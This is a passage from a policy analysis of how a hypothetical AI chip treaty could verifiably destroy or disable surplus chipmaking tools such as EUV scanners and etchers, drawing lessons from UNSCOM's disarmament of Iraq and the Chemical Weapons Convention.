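| Destroy | 2 flow-forming machines, 2 vacuum furnaces, 1 balancing machine | 5 |
| Ban from missile work, tag and monitor | 7 specialty welders, 2 sets of test equipment, 1 laser cutter, 1 riveting machine | 11 |
| Release for permitted work | 54 turning and milling machines, 16 ordinary welders, 9 presses and 19 others | 98 |

The five machines UNSCOM had Iraq destroy did the hardest jobs. The flow-forming machines shaped combustion chambers and nozzles, the furnaces joined their parts and heated the metal to soften it, and the balancing machine balanced the fast-spinning pumps that feed fuel into the engine. UNSCOM released 98 machines, about 86 percent of the total, because they had permitted uses and Iraq had plenty of similar machines elsewhere. Destroying them would have hurt Iraqi industry without delaying an engine program by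 much.

A chip treaty could apply the same test of whether a tool does an indispensable job and whether its owner could easily replace it. An EUV scanner clearly qualifies for destruction, but a cleaning machine that several Chinese companies mass-produce does not, even if a fab cannot run without it. The comparison is limited because UNSCOM could take away the flow-forming machines and leave Iraq able to make pumps, whereas phone processors need the same scanners as AI chips.

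Iraq protested against the decision and carried it out only in July 1995. In 1994, it had also secretly imported a large vacuum furnace, ordered before Resolution 687 specifically to make Al Hussein engines. Iraq declared this furnace in late 1995, and UNSCOM tagged its parts while investigating. In mid-1998, Iraq began installing the furnace at a declared missile-engine plant, with UNSCOM monitoring the work. Within three years of destroying two furnaces, Iraq was close to replacing at least one of them.

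### The demolition of Al Hakam

Iraq built Al Hakam in 1988 to make biological weapons, and it became the program's main factory, but it was doing civilian work when inspectors first saw it. UNMOVIC later reviewed its history in *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials*. By 1991 Iraq had removed the obvious signs of weapons work and was using, or trying to use, the fermenters to make yeast for animal feed. Other equipment made a bacterial insecticide. The factory expanded over the next four years while UNSCOM gathered evidence about its past, and Iraq admitted its real purpose only in July 1995.

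The demolition took more than a month and ended in June 1996. A United Nations (1996) press release describes a remote site 60 kilometers southwest of Baghdad, with about 20 large buildings spread over an area of three by six kilometers. Iraqi workers blew up every building with several tonnes of explosives and removed the water, sewage and electrical systems. Twenty UNSCOM staff from seven countries, including demolition experts, engineers and scientists, supervised them. The workers left the roads so that inspectors could come back and check that nobody was rebuilding.

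The workers also extensively damaged several hundred pieces of equipment and set them in concrete "to prevent future repair and use." A dented fermenter still has usable valves, motors and sensors, but anyone who wanted them would first have to break open the concrete, which is slow and leaves traces. The concrete also keeps the remains of many machines together where inspectors can find them again.

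UNSCOM handed some furniture, air conditioners, chillers and other dual-use equipment to the Iraqi authorities instead of destroying it. It planned to tag the key dual-use items and have its experts in Baghdad monitor how Iraq used them. It also had equipment from other sites brought to Al Hakam for destruction. About 40 pieces came from a factory that made foot-and-mouth vaccine, where Iraq had also produced botulinum toxin, 17 from laboratories at Salman Pak, and six from an agricultural research center. With the 300 or more pieces from Al Hakam, the total was at least about 360. Using one site made supervision easier, and would probably also suit small chipmaking tools, though not large scanners.

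At the vaccine factory, "rendering harmless" meant disabling the air-handling system rather than demolishing the buildings. UNSCOM left the buildings standing because Iraq had built the factory for animal vaccines and used it for weapons only temporarily. With the air-handling system disabled, UNSCOM saw no need to destroy the steam generator, the water plant or the sewage treatment system. Fermenters, centrifuges and freeze dryers also stayed, with tags on them. The factory had not operated since 1992, so nobody learned how long the disabled air system would have delayed a determined owner. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors had chosen which equipment to destroy there based largely on Iraq's declarations and what the staff remembered, along with samples.

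### The chemical plants and Iraq's complaint

UNSCOM counted production equipment most carefully in the chemical program. According to the report that Türk and van Walsum circulated, Iraq declared 553 pieces at 15 plants. These included reactors, condensers and heat exchangers, as well as the presses and welding machines that made bomb casings. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 405 pieces and found another 75 that the war had already broken. The remaining several dozen lay under the rubble of bombed buildings.

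Under UNSCOM's supervision, Iraq used a hydrolysis plant, which breaks chemicals down with water, to destroy nerve agents and their ingredients, and then destroyed the plant's remaining equipment. A similar arrangement might let a chipmaker finish the wafers already in its fab before giving up a scanner, provided that inspectors counted the wafers.

In addition to the 553 pieces, UNSCOM had Iraq destroy 197 pieces of glass equipment in 1997. Iraq had taken these from its main chemical weapons site before inspectors arrived in 1991, then moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. In *A Factual Report about the Implementation of Iraq's Obligations*, Iraq said that it had sent the glassware to a light-bulb factory to set up a glass workshop, and that it declared the pieces once an inventory found them in an unopened container.

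The 405 pieces and the glassware make 602 in all, which UNSCOM rounds to about 600. Iraq's figures vary. For September and October 1997, *A Factual Report* gives 385 pieces of production equipment in one place and 375 in another, while the list in *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Hamdoon, 1997) adds up to 382. Adding the 150 pieces that Iraq says it destroyed by mid-1994 gives a total of 525 to 535, about 70 fewer than UNSCOM's. The two sides may have differed over what counted as a piece, a problem that would recur with multi-chamber etchers.

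UNSCOM's choice of equipment angered Iraq. Hamdoon's letter enclosed one from Aziz, who accused UNSCOM of destroying civilian factories, equipment and instruments "through arbitrary decisions" while an embargo prevented Iraq from replacing them. An appendix listed Iraq's losses, which at Al Hakam included microscopes, refrigerators, an egg incubator, a slide projector and thousands of scientific books and periodicals. *A Factual Report* adds that UNSCOM had previously allowed Iraq to use the chemical equipment it condemned in 1997.

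UNSCOM's 1999 report explains why it reopened old decisions. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons industry, fled the country, and Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents. They showed that Iraq had misled UNSCOM for four years, so UNSCOM had to revise conclusions that had accepted Iraq's declarations at face value. UNSCOM also disputed that it had to prove an item was forbidden, because the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure. According to the United Nations press release, UNSCOM spent several years documenting how Iraq had used the equipment at Al Hakam before deciding what to destroy.

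UNSCOM released most of the Project 1728 machines, which also makes it hard to call its decisions arbitrary in general. But the complaint has some force at Al Hakam, where UNSCOM appears to have applied a stricter rule. It judged the missile machines by what they could do and whether Iraq had others like them, but seems to have judged biological and chemical equipment more by what Iraq had bought or used it for. It left 18 pieces of chemical equipment at ordinary factories, under monitoring, because Iraq said it had never used them for weapons or planned to. A refrigerator from a weapons laboratory is no more dangerous than one from a hospital, so destroying it punishes the owner more than it delays a new program. A chipmaking scanner's past use likewise does not affect breakout time.

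Owners of chipmaking tools would also want a decision to release a tool to be final. A treaty could make such decisions final unless the owner had lied in its declaration. This would be fairer than the position Iraq was in after 1995, and would give owners another reason to declare everything.

### Destruction that nobody recorded

Iraq damaged its own case far more by destroying things in secret. In the summer of 1991 it blew up, buried or melted large quantities of weapons, parts and tools that it had hidden from UNSCOM, which it admitted in March 1992. CNS (2008) reproduces UNSCOM's explanation of the resulting problems and quotes a letter in which Iraq conceded that the destruction "was carried out entirely unrecorded." Iraq had not expected anyone to ask for proof.

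The imported Scud missiles were the easiest to account for. The supplier had given UNSCOM delivery figures and engine serial numbers. Years later, inspectors dug up the wreckage and identified engines from 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. By November 1997, UNSCOM's members were satisfied that they could account for 817 of the 819 missiles Iraq had imported.

Iraq said it had destroyed about 108 tonnes of engine components and production tools. It said it had melted 77 tonnes of this in foundries, including 15 tonnes that it had first blown up and buried, then dug up. Iraq showed inspectors 91 metal ingots weighing 89 tonnes in total, which was more than it claimed to have melted. But the foundries had been melting other scrap at the same time, and only 24 ingots contained signs of engine production. When the totals still did not match, Iraq said it had thrown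 some of the parts into rivers. Inspectors recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the declared two tonnes.

UNSCOM first tried to account for the parts individually, then by their combined weight. When both methods failed, it abandoned the accounting and asked experts to judge how far Iraq's engine program had got. They concluded in July 1998 that Iraq had been able to assemble a small number of engines by the end of 1990. That finding did not establish whether the tools still existed.

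Some of the tools had survived the summer of 1991. Iraq admitted in 1996 that it had held back the most important tooling, packed it so that it would still be usable, and buried it at a site belonging to the Special Republican Guard. It claimed to have dug up and destroyed this tooling in March 1992, again without witnesses. Iraq also said it had destroyed 15 special missile warheads at Nibai on July 9, 1991, but UNSCOM checked an aerial photograph from that day and found no warheads or destruction there.

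In July 1991, Iraq showed inspectors large pieces of nuclear research equipment that it had wrecked, although the resolution did not require this and the equipment could not have helped make material for weapons. The destruction made the inspectors suspicious, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Again Vows U.N. Access to Nuclear Sites*, they got no meaningful explanation.

Iraq may have told the truth about most of what it destroyed. American teams searched the country after the 2003 invasion and did not find the weapons they sought. But in the 1990s Iraq could not prove that it had nothing left, so it remained under sanctions for years. UNMOVIC concludes that requiring proof of a negative leads to endless inspections.

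Chipmakers routinely scrap old tools or strip them for parts, so a treaty could easily create the same problem even if everyone is honest. It should credit scanners that an owner scraps after the baseline date only if inspectors are present. Melting would be the worst method, however thorough, because it removes the serial numbers and leaves metal that could have come from anything.

### Equipment that Iraq repaired

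Iraq rebuilt some equipment that it had destroyed under supervision. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on January 27, 2003, that Iraq had rebuilt several casting chambers destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision (Blix, 2003, *An Update on Inspection*). Workers use these chambers to pour solid propellant into missile motors and let it harden. On February 14, Blix added that the chambers had originally been for the Badr 2000 missile. Missile experts had confirmed that the rebuilt chambers could produce motors for missiles with a range well above 150 kilometers, so the chambers were still banned (Blix, 2003, *Report by Hans Blix*).

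Blix did not explain in these briefings how the Iraqis had damaged the chambers or how they later repaired them. UNSCOM's 1999 table lists two pieces of casting and curing equipment for the Badr 2000, which may be the same chambers, but records only that Iraq destroyed them under supervision. Nobody can tell from such an entry whether the original damage was too light or the repair was unusually difficult. Either way, Iraq could repair equipment that the records list as destroyed. A destruction certificate should state which parts the crew damaged and how, so that others can judge whether a repair is feasible.

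Iraq also repaired chemical processing equipment that it had destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, and installed it at a plant in Fallujah to make chlorine and phenols, which both have ordinary industrial uses. In January 2003, UNMOVIC was still deciding whether to have this equipment destroyed a second time. Iraq could not freely import machinery, so it had good reason to repair what it had, even if it had no plans for chemical weapons. Chinese chipmakers who could no longer buy ASML's scanners would be in a similar position, with much more money and engineering talent for repairs.

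No inspectors were in Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had stopped its earlier secret missile projects once monitoring was fully working, and resumed banned missile activities only after the inspectors left. Iraq itself declared the chambers and the Fallujah equipment to UNMOVIC. If Iraq had not declared them, inspectors would have had to notice that machines listed as scrap were back in use.

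These were a few failures among hundreds of pieces of equipment, and UNMOVIC did not report that anyone had recovered the fermenters from the concrete at Al Hakam. Casting chambers may have been unusually easy to repair, because they need much less precision than a scanner's optics. The failures are still a reason not to count a machine as destroyed just because an inspector watched someone damage it.

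### Tagged machines that disappeared

Inspectors tagged and monitored machines that they chose not to destroy. In the chemical field alone, they labeled 367 pieces of dual-use equipment, according to Iraq's *A Factual Report*. They monitored about 80 sites and installed 35 cameras and 22 air samplers at 13 of them. This allowed Iraqi factories to keep working but required continued checks.

Small losses occurred even while UNSCOM was in Iraq. UNSCOM had released four heavy trailers that Iraq had bought to turn into mobile missile launchers but had not converted. Inspectors later saw three of them, and Iraq said thieves had taken the fourth. Tracing equipment became a larger task after the four-year gap in inspections. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003), in January 2003 the IAEA was trying to find out where Iraq had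 moved certain dual-use materials and how it had used them.

The IAEA's inspectors had to leave Iraq before they could finish their work, just ahead of the American-led invasion in March 2003. The United States then kept UN weapons inspectors out, apart from two IAEA visits, in June 2003 to investigate looting at Iraq's main nuclear complex and in August 2004 to take an inventory of uranium. In October 2004, the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. agency worried about Iraq's missing nuclear materials* reported on a letter from the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, to the Security Council. Satellite images showed that people had dismantled entire buildings that had housed IAEA-sealed high-precision equipment. The missing machines included milling machines and electron-beam welders, which have both civilian and military uses. Some industrial material from Iraq had turned up in other countries, but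 not the high-precision machines.

ElBaradei described the dismantling as widespread and apparently systematic. The IAEA had received no declarations about the sites from any state since March 2003, so it relied on satellite imagery and whatever turned up abroad. A seal can reveal that someone has opened or moved a machine only if an inspector checks it. The Iraqi government and the arrangement under which it admitted inspectors no longer existed, but the government had not broken these seals to leave an agreement.

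That possibility tends to get less attention than a deliberate breakout. Looters would struggle to take a whole scanner, but they could carry off some of its parts. States that stored their surplus scanners would depend on every storage site staying under a functioning government's control for as long as the treaty lasted. Al Hakam did not carry this risk because its fermenters had been destroyed.

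### Conversion under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention set a general rule for the problem UNSCOM had faced, and applied it to states that had joined voluntarily. It distinguishes specialized equipment at chemical weapons plants, such as the reactors that make the agent and the machines that fill munitions, from standard equipment used throughout the chemical industry. It also allows plants to be converted to peaceful production. States declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23.

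Conversion made the ban easier to accept for states that wanted to keep a useful factory. It can work in the chemical industry because a weapons plant has distinctive features, and removing them makes it less suited to making weapons. An AI chip fab has hardly any such features, so if a treaty copied the convention's distinction, the owner could classify every scanner as standard and keep the whole fab. The distinction would have to rest on how hard a tool is to replace, as it did when UNSCOM picked five machines out of more than a hundred.

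## Making scanners, etchers and deposition tools unusable

An EUV scanner weighs 180 tons and has about 100,000 components, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reproduced. Many are parts such as cables, pumps and brackets that the owner could easily replace, so destroying them would produce a lot of scrap but little delay. In Iraq, UNSCOM condemned the few machines that did the hardest jobs and released the ones that Iraq had plenty of. The parties to a chip treaty could choose which parts of a machine to destroy in much the same way.

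A part is critical if the tool can't run without it, few companies make it, it takes a long time to replace, and it can be traced, for example by a serial number in the maker's records. Without traceability, an owner could hand over a worn-out spare and keep the good part.

### The critical parts of an EUV scanner

The light source fires a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Each droplet turns into plasma, which gives off EUV light. Commercial machines now produce more than 600 watts of it, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* (2026). ASML needed more than 20 years to reach that level, working with the German laser maker TRUMPF and Cymer, an American company it bought in 2013. As late as 2012, Cymer's sources in ASML's early scanners delivered no more than 11 watts during exposure, according to Tom's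 Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (2026).

A state that had to develop its own light source would start far behind. The Shanghai startup Langdao Silex recently exhibited a prototype that it says produces more than 15 watts and contains about 90 percent Chinese components. It expects to need another three to five years to commercialize it. Tom's Hardware notes that the company did not switch the prototype on at the trade fair. The company also seems to have measured the output at the plasma, while ASML measures it after a mirror has collected and focused the light, so the real gap is probably even wider than 15 watts against ASML's 600.

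That mirror, called the collector, sits close to the exploding tin, which gradually dirties it, so chipmakers have to clean or replace it from time to time and may well have spares. If a treaty required the destruction of only the collectors, a country that broke the treaty could start installing spares on the first day.

The projection optics, which shrink the mask's pattern and focus it on the wafer, are the best candidate for destruction of all the parts in the scanner. They use mirrors instead of lenses because most materials absorb EUV light. Zeiss, another German company, supplies the mirrors, each of which has up to 100 very thin layers of silicon and molybdenum. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that "even ASML could not build an EUV machine without Zeiss." The mirrors take months to produce, according to Zeiss's website, as cited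 in Potkin's December 2025 Reuters report, *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*.

The stages carry the mask and the wafer and have to move them in step to within about a nanometer. They are very hard to copy well, although Nikon and Canon, the two Japanese scanner makers, have long experience with similar mechanisms. The scanner needs a vacuum vessel because air absorbs EUV light too. The vessel is large and has to be clean and accurately made, but a good engineering company could probably build one.

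ASML's control software contains "millions of lines of code," according to The Next Web (2024). No other company could quickly rewrite it. But anyone with a copy can make another, so inspectors could never be sure they had erased every copy.

The scanner needs all six parts, so only the other three tests can distinguish between them. The ratings below are rough judgments and assume that the makers keep records of serial numbers.

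| Part | Few makers? | Slow to replace? | Traceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Yes | Yes, though some of its components are routine spares | Yes, by component |
| Collector mirror | Yes | Only if the owner has no spares | Yes |
| Projection optics | Yes, Zeiss alone supplies ASML | Yes | Yes, mirror by mirror |
| Stages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vacuum vessel | Probably not | Less than the others | Yes |
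| Control software | Yes | Yes to rewrite, no to copy | No |

### Lenses in DUV scanners

ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to a customer in China, so China's surplus scanners would all be DUV machines. These use lenses instead of mirrors, and their lasers need no molten tin. The lenses are the obvious critical part, and recent reporting suggests China still depends on foreign ones.

The Chinese company Yuliangsheng helped develop an immersion DUV scanner that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is testing. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the machine uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* cites people in the industry who said such lenses may be available on the Chinese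 secondary market. It also reports that Yuliangsheng aimed to build twelve machines by the end of 2026.

If this is right, scrapping ASML's DUV scanners carelessly could do harm. A state that gave up 24 of them but kept the lenses might already have the hardest part to make for 24 Chinese scanners, assuming engineers could adapt lenses from the older models. The treaty would then have left the state with scanners that, unlike the ones it gave up, don't depend on ASML for service.

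### Destroying the same parts in every machine

By stripping some disabled scanners to repair others, the owner can put back together

M = min(n₁ + s₁, n₂ + s₂, …)

scanners, where n is the number of parts of each type that survive in the scanners and s is the number of spares. The part with the lowest total sets the limit.

Suppose inspectors destroy one critical part in each of 24 scanners, with the damage spread evenly over six types of part. That leaves 20 of each type, so the owner can assemble 20 working scanners. If they instead destroy the projection optics in all 24, the owner can assemble none without spare optics. With three undeclared spare sets, it can assemble three.

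Destroying a second type of part in every scanner protects against hidden spares of the first. If the owner has three spare sets of optics but only one spare light source, it can restore only one scanner. Destroying each further type adds less protection, because an owner with no optics cannot use the stages it kept.

The baseline declaration should therefore include spares, even those in toolmakers' and suppliers' warehouses, as well as parts from retired machines. Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* describes an ASML document that lists 314 EUV scanners in use and 26 decommissioned. If the optics from those 26 are still in good condition, they could be used to repair more scanners than the 24 in the example.

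### Why etchers and deposition tools are harder to disable

Each chamber of an etcher contains a chuck, a plate that holds the wafer and controls its temperature. A radio-frequency power supply creates the plasma, pumps remove the waste, and a robot arm in the central unit moves the wafers. Deposition tools often have a similar layout, but some of the etching parts are replaced by a heated plate, an inlet that spreads gas evenly over the wafer, or a metal target.

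An etcher can't run without a chuck or a power supply, but these parts mostly fail the other tests. Several companies make them, and they wear out, so fabs keep them in stock. Besides the larger Chinese toolmakers, SiCarrier, a company with reported ties to Huawei, has its own etching and epitaxy machines, according to TrendForce. (Epitaxy is a way of depositing a film whose crystal structure continues that of the wafer.)

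Owners can often move chambers between machines of the same family, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a state has 100 surplus etchers with four chambers each, and inspectors destroy one chamber in every machine. The state still has 300 chambers, enough to fill 75 machines. Using the invented figures from earlier, 272 chambers could process all 240,000 wafers that the treaty permits in a year. Every surplus etcher would be listed as disabled, but the state would still have enough etching capacity to double its permitted output.

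There is also a large trade in used tools. Dealers and toolmakers buy old machines, clean them, replace worn parts and resell them, often to fabs that make older kinds of chip. Potkin's sources said that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, and that intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer. After being refurbished a few times, an etcher may contain parts from several others, so its serial number is a poor guide to what is inside. Refurbishers expect the machines they buy to have something broken, so a disabled etcher is an ordinary purchase for them.

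Removing a single part is therefore a poor way to disable these tools. Unless the treaty requires the destruction of every chamber and the central unit, the owner could have the machines working again within months. Full destruction makes most sense for the few types that an owner would struggle to replace, such as the best machines for cutting very deep, narrow holes. For ordinary types, it may be enough to count the machines and rely on the shortage of scanners.

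### Software locks and remote shutdown

The methods for disabling a scanner, ordered from easiest to hardest to reverse, are locking it with software, removing parts and holding them in custody, damaging critical parts, and completely dismantling the machine and shredding it.

ASML may already be able to lock its EUV scanners remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company had told Dutch officials it could disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. Bloomberg's sources were all anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, the Bangkok Post's edited version of the story. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had hinted at something similar when he told CNN that an invader would find the factory "non-operable." The Next Web adds that ASML could reportedly trigger the shutdown through the software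 updates the machines need during maintenance.

ASML could presumably reverse the lock as easily as it applied it. A government without ASML's help could disconnect the scanners before the command arrived, refuse updates, restore an earlier copy of the software, or replace the control computers. How well these steps would work is hard to judge because ASML has not disclosed how the lock works. Some customers would find them easier because they share the maintenance with ASML and have access to their own machines' systems.

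Disconnecting a scanner would at least warn the other parties. According to the document Jacobs describes, ASML can detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across its EUV machines. But a surplus scanner that is already switched off might need a separate alarm.

ASML can also refuse to supply parts. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV scanners quickly stop working without them. But a state with 24 idle scanners could strip them for parts to keep its six permitted machines running for some time, so leaving the surplus intact weakens an embargo on parts.

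The reported shut-off applies only to EUV scanners. A software lock on DUV machines might not last, because engineers who can upgrade the machines without ASML's help might also get around the lock. Chinese fabs have been improving ASML's immersion DUV scanners with grey-market parts and reverse engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, which relays another Financial Times report.

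A remote lock also gives one company, and the government that regulates it, power over other countries' factories. China would be unlikely to trust a lock controlled from the Netherlands, and any government would worry that a hacker could use it. A lock on only the surplus machines would be less alarming. It would probably work best as a temporary measure, since ASML could lock all the surplus scanners within hours and keep them locked until a destruction crew arrived.

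### Taking parts into custody

Inspectors could instead remove the projection optics and keep them. The owner could undo this by seizing the optics or by buying or making replacements. Seizure is much harder if the optics are abroad, because the owner would have to persuade another government to return them.

According to the ASML document, customers cannot remove or transport EUV scanners without the company's involvement, because the machines need special handling. If that also applies to the optics, ASML's engineers would have to take them out, and a state that broke the treaty would need someone with the same skills to put them back. Owners who trained their own staff for this work would shorten their breakout time, so the treaty should assign it to outside engineers.

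Custody has the same advantages as storage, because the parties could release a few sets of optics in an emergency and the owner keeps its property. But someone has to keep the mirrors clean and dry for many years, and the owner and the custodian would probably argue about any that came back damaged.

Finding a country that both the United States and China trusted to hold the optics would be difficult. Zeiss in Germany and ASML in the Netherlands could look after them best, but both countries are American allies. The United States and China could hold some of each other's optics as hostages, but neither would have much reason to return them in a crisis.

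### Breaking the critical parts

Breaking the optics removes the need for a custodian to hold them. A crew could take them out and break them in a day or two, without the care needed to remove them intact. The owner would then have to repair or replace the optics.

Some damage that looks severe can be repaired. An electrician with the wiring diagrams can repair a scanner even if every cable has been cut. A specialist may also be able to repair a mirror with a scratched or dirty coating by stripping the coating and applying a new one, if the glass underneath still has the right shape. A crew therefore has to ruin the shape of the mirror. For a stage, the crew should destroy the motors and the measuring system as well as bend the frame.

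Replacing the broken parts is likely to take almost as long as replacing the whole scanner only if the parts' makers refuse to sell or have no spare capacity. Zeiss could respond to a large order by expanding, as ASML is doing now. Damaging only the optics also leaves most of the machine intact, so each new set of mirrors the owner obtained would give it another working scanner, while a state that had to buy whole scanners would need all the other parts too.

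### Dismantling and shredding

The most thorough method is to take the whole scanner apart and shred all its precision parts. Nobody could then repair it, and the owner would need a new one. The owner would still have trained engineers, technical manuals and perhaps detailed drawings.

Shredding more than the optics takes longer and produces tons of scrap. It also deprives the owner of parts it could study, which matters for a state trying to develop its own scanner.

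### The Shenzhen prototype and the limits of salvage

Potkin reported that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and was producing EUV light, but it had not made any working chips. Two people who knew about the project said the team was salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying ASML suppliers' parts secondhand. One of them and another source said the team also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

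All these sources were anonymous, and the Chinese government and Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, did not respond to Reuters. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Potkin had firmer evidence for part of the story, since listings on Alibaba's auction site showed older ASML lithography equipment being sold in China as recently as October 2025.

Reports in 2026 have confirmed the general effort but not the salvage. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the Huawei executive Richard Yu told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment but did not say when it would be ready. The Tribune reported in October that the prototype still had not produced a working chip. The government is aiming for one in 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

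Outside experts are more skeptical. Most of those in The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (2026) thought 2028 was unrealistic and that a fully functional machine could be a decade away, though they conceded that China was moving faster than they had expected. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also cites experts who doubted that China could develop a viable machine within ten years. Ahn noted that China had announced a DUV scanner some years earlier, but he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

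The article on SoylentNews goes further and says that nobody could build an EUV scanner from spare or scrap parts. Potkin's sources could still be right, because salvaged parts may help a team build a prototype that produces light but be far too few for a scanner that prints chips all day.

If the sources are right, the treaty should not let the owner keep any optics. The prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team could not get mirrors like Zeiss's. A few sets of mirrors from scrapped EUV scanners might remove the project's biggest obstacle.

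Broken parts could also help engineers copy the equipment. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart components from EUV and DUV scanners and trying to reassemble them, to learn how to copy them. Such a team can still learn how ASML designed a motor that no longer runs, and can study a mirror's layers from half of it. To prevent this, inspectors would have to shred parts that they could otherwise disable with a single cut.

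The rules for DUV scanners would need to be nearly as strict as those for EUV scanners. The team reportedly used parts from older ASML machines, like those on sale in China, to help build an EUV prototype. Those older machines are presumably DUV models. If a treaty required EUV scanners to be shredded but let owners sell parts from DUV ones, those parts might be used to build another prototype.

Suppliers are another possible source of parts. American officials told Bloomberg that ASML had sent China equipment specially designed for EUV machines. ASML denies this, and the officials have published no evidence. The Economist reported that industry experts considered it highly unlikely that a whole scanner had reached China, but some thought related components might have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other companies. The treaty's ban on salvage would therefore have to cover the same parts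 when a supplier sells them separately.

A ban on selling precision parts costs the owner some resale value, but it is a cheap precaution even if Potkin's sources exaggerated. The hardest case is spare parts for scanners that stay in permitted use, because those scanners will need them for years. The treaty could, for instance, let ASML hold a small stock of salvaged collectors outside the owner's country, but that stock should not include projection optics.

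### Removing toxic residues before cutting

Cutting into a chipmaking tool can expose workers to chemicals left inside it. Many etchers use compounds of fluorine, chlorine or bromine, and the residues on their walls can react with moist air to form corrosive acids. One of these, hydrofluoric acid, passes through the skin and can damage bone. Deposition tools may have dust in their exhaust pipes that catches fire in air, and some of these tools have processed compounds of arsenic or phosphorus.

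EUV scanners contain tin deposits and use hydrogen to keep tin off the mirrors. Hydrogen can burn or explode if it mixes with air, and can combine with tin to form stannane, a toxic gas. The lasers in DUV scanners contain fluorine. Breaking mirrors and lenses makes fine dust that workers should not breathe.

The crew first has to disconnect the power and gas supplies, flush the pipes with an inert gas such as nitrogen and test the air inside. It then drains the coolant and removes the residues in a ventilated area. Cutting should start only after further samples come back clean. Fabs already do much of this when they sell or move a tool. A shredding plant that normally handles cars would not be prepared for it, so a treaty might need a few specialized sites.

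Decontamination also gives a dishonest owner a chance to keep valuable parts. The machine stands open for days, and the owner has a good reason to keep people away from it. The owner could replace a good mirror with a damaged one, or send a valuable part out for "cleaning" and return a different one. Inspectors should therefore record the parts' serial numbers before the work starts and have the same protective equipment as the crew, so that they can watch up close. The treaty could also set a time limit on decontamination, so that an owner could not delay destruction indefinitely by reporting new contamination.

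### An illustrative destruction standard

The table gives an illustrative draft standard for one EUV scanner and one etcher. All the dimensions and deadlines are invented. The idea of listing cuts that an inspector can measure comes from the CFE Treaty.

| Step | One EUV scanner | One etcher with four chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Present the tool | Inspectors check the serial numbers of the light source, collector, every mirror and all the stages, in the fab, before anyone removes a part | Inspectors check the serial numbers of the central unit and all four chambers |
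| Decontaminate | Within 30 days, with inspectors present | Within 14 days, with inspectors present |
| Destroy the critical parts | Grind at least 5 millimeters off the whole reflecting surface of every mirror, including the collector, then crush the mirrors into pieces no larger than 10 millimeters. Shred the droplet generator, the laser's amplifiers, and the motors and position sensors of the stages | Shred the chucks, the plasma sources and their power supplies |
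| Cut the body | Cut out every surface on which the optics or stages were mounted, and cut the vacuum vessel into at least four pieces, away from its joints | Cut each chamber in half through the wafer opening and the sealing surface of the lid. Cut the central unit through every port and cut up the robot |
| Destroy the controls | Shred the control computers and all storage devices. ASML cancels the machine's software license | Shred the controller and its storage devices |
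| Limit salvage | The owner may keep pumps, chillers, cabinets, cables and the outer frame | The owner may keep pumps, cables and the outer frame |
| Give credit | After inspectors have matched every critical part to the declaration | Chamber by chamber, with no credit for the central unit until all its chambers are gone |

Some of these steps are deliberately redundant. Grinding ruins a mirror's shape, and crushing it afterwards lets inspectors see that it is unusable without measuring it. Cutting out the mounting surfaces prevents the owner from fitting new optics into the old vessel, much as cutting the turret opening kept a new turret off an old tank. An owner with a spare vessel could get around those cuts but would still have no optics to put in it.

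For a DUV scanner, the crew would crush every element of the projection lens and destroy the laser. For a deposition tool, the crew could follow the steps in the etcher's column, applying them to the heated plates and gas inlets instead of the chucks and plasma sources.

Independent engineers could test this standard and any later changes to it. They should plan a repair using the remains of several machines and all the parts an owner is allowed to keep, because a real owner would have several wrecked machines to take parts from. If the repair would take much less time than buying a new machine, the standard would have to require more cuts to each machine.

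The cuts listed for scanners would probably do well in such a test, because the engineers would need new optics, stages and most of a light source. The cuts listed for etchers ruin the machine just as completely but would probably do much worse, because the engineers could suggest buying a used etcher from a dealer.

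## Verifying that a tool was destroyed or stays disabled

A destruction standard specifies which parts a crew must break. Inspectors still have to establish that the parts came from a declared machine, that the crew broke all of them, and that nobody has put the machine back together since. A useful model is the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement that a surplus AI chip counts as working until the CTB, the treaty's technical body, certifies its destruction. The agreement would also forbid owners to destroy chips without oversight, require the CTB to approve the methods, and require a destruction certificate at the end of each case.

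For chipmaking tools, the rule would put the burden of proof on the owner. If nobody could find one of the 24 surplus scanners, the state would be counted as having one scanner too many until the owner accounted for the machine. Without the rule, the other parties would have to show that the scanner still works somewhere. Iraq could not prove what it had secretly destroyed in 1991, and under a rule like this it would have known beforehand that unwitnessed destruction would not count.

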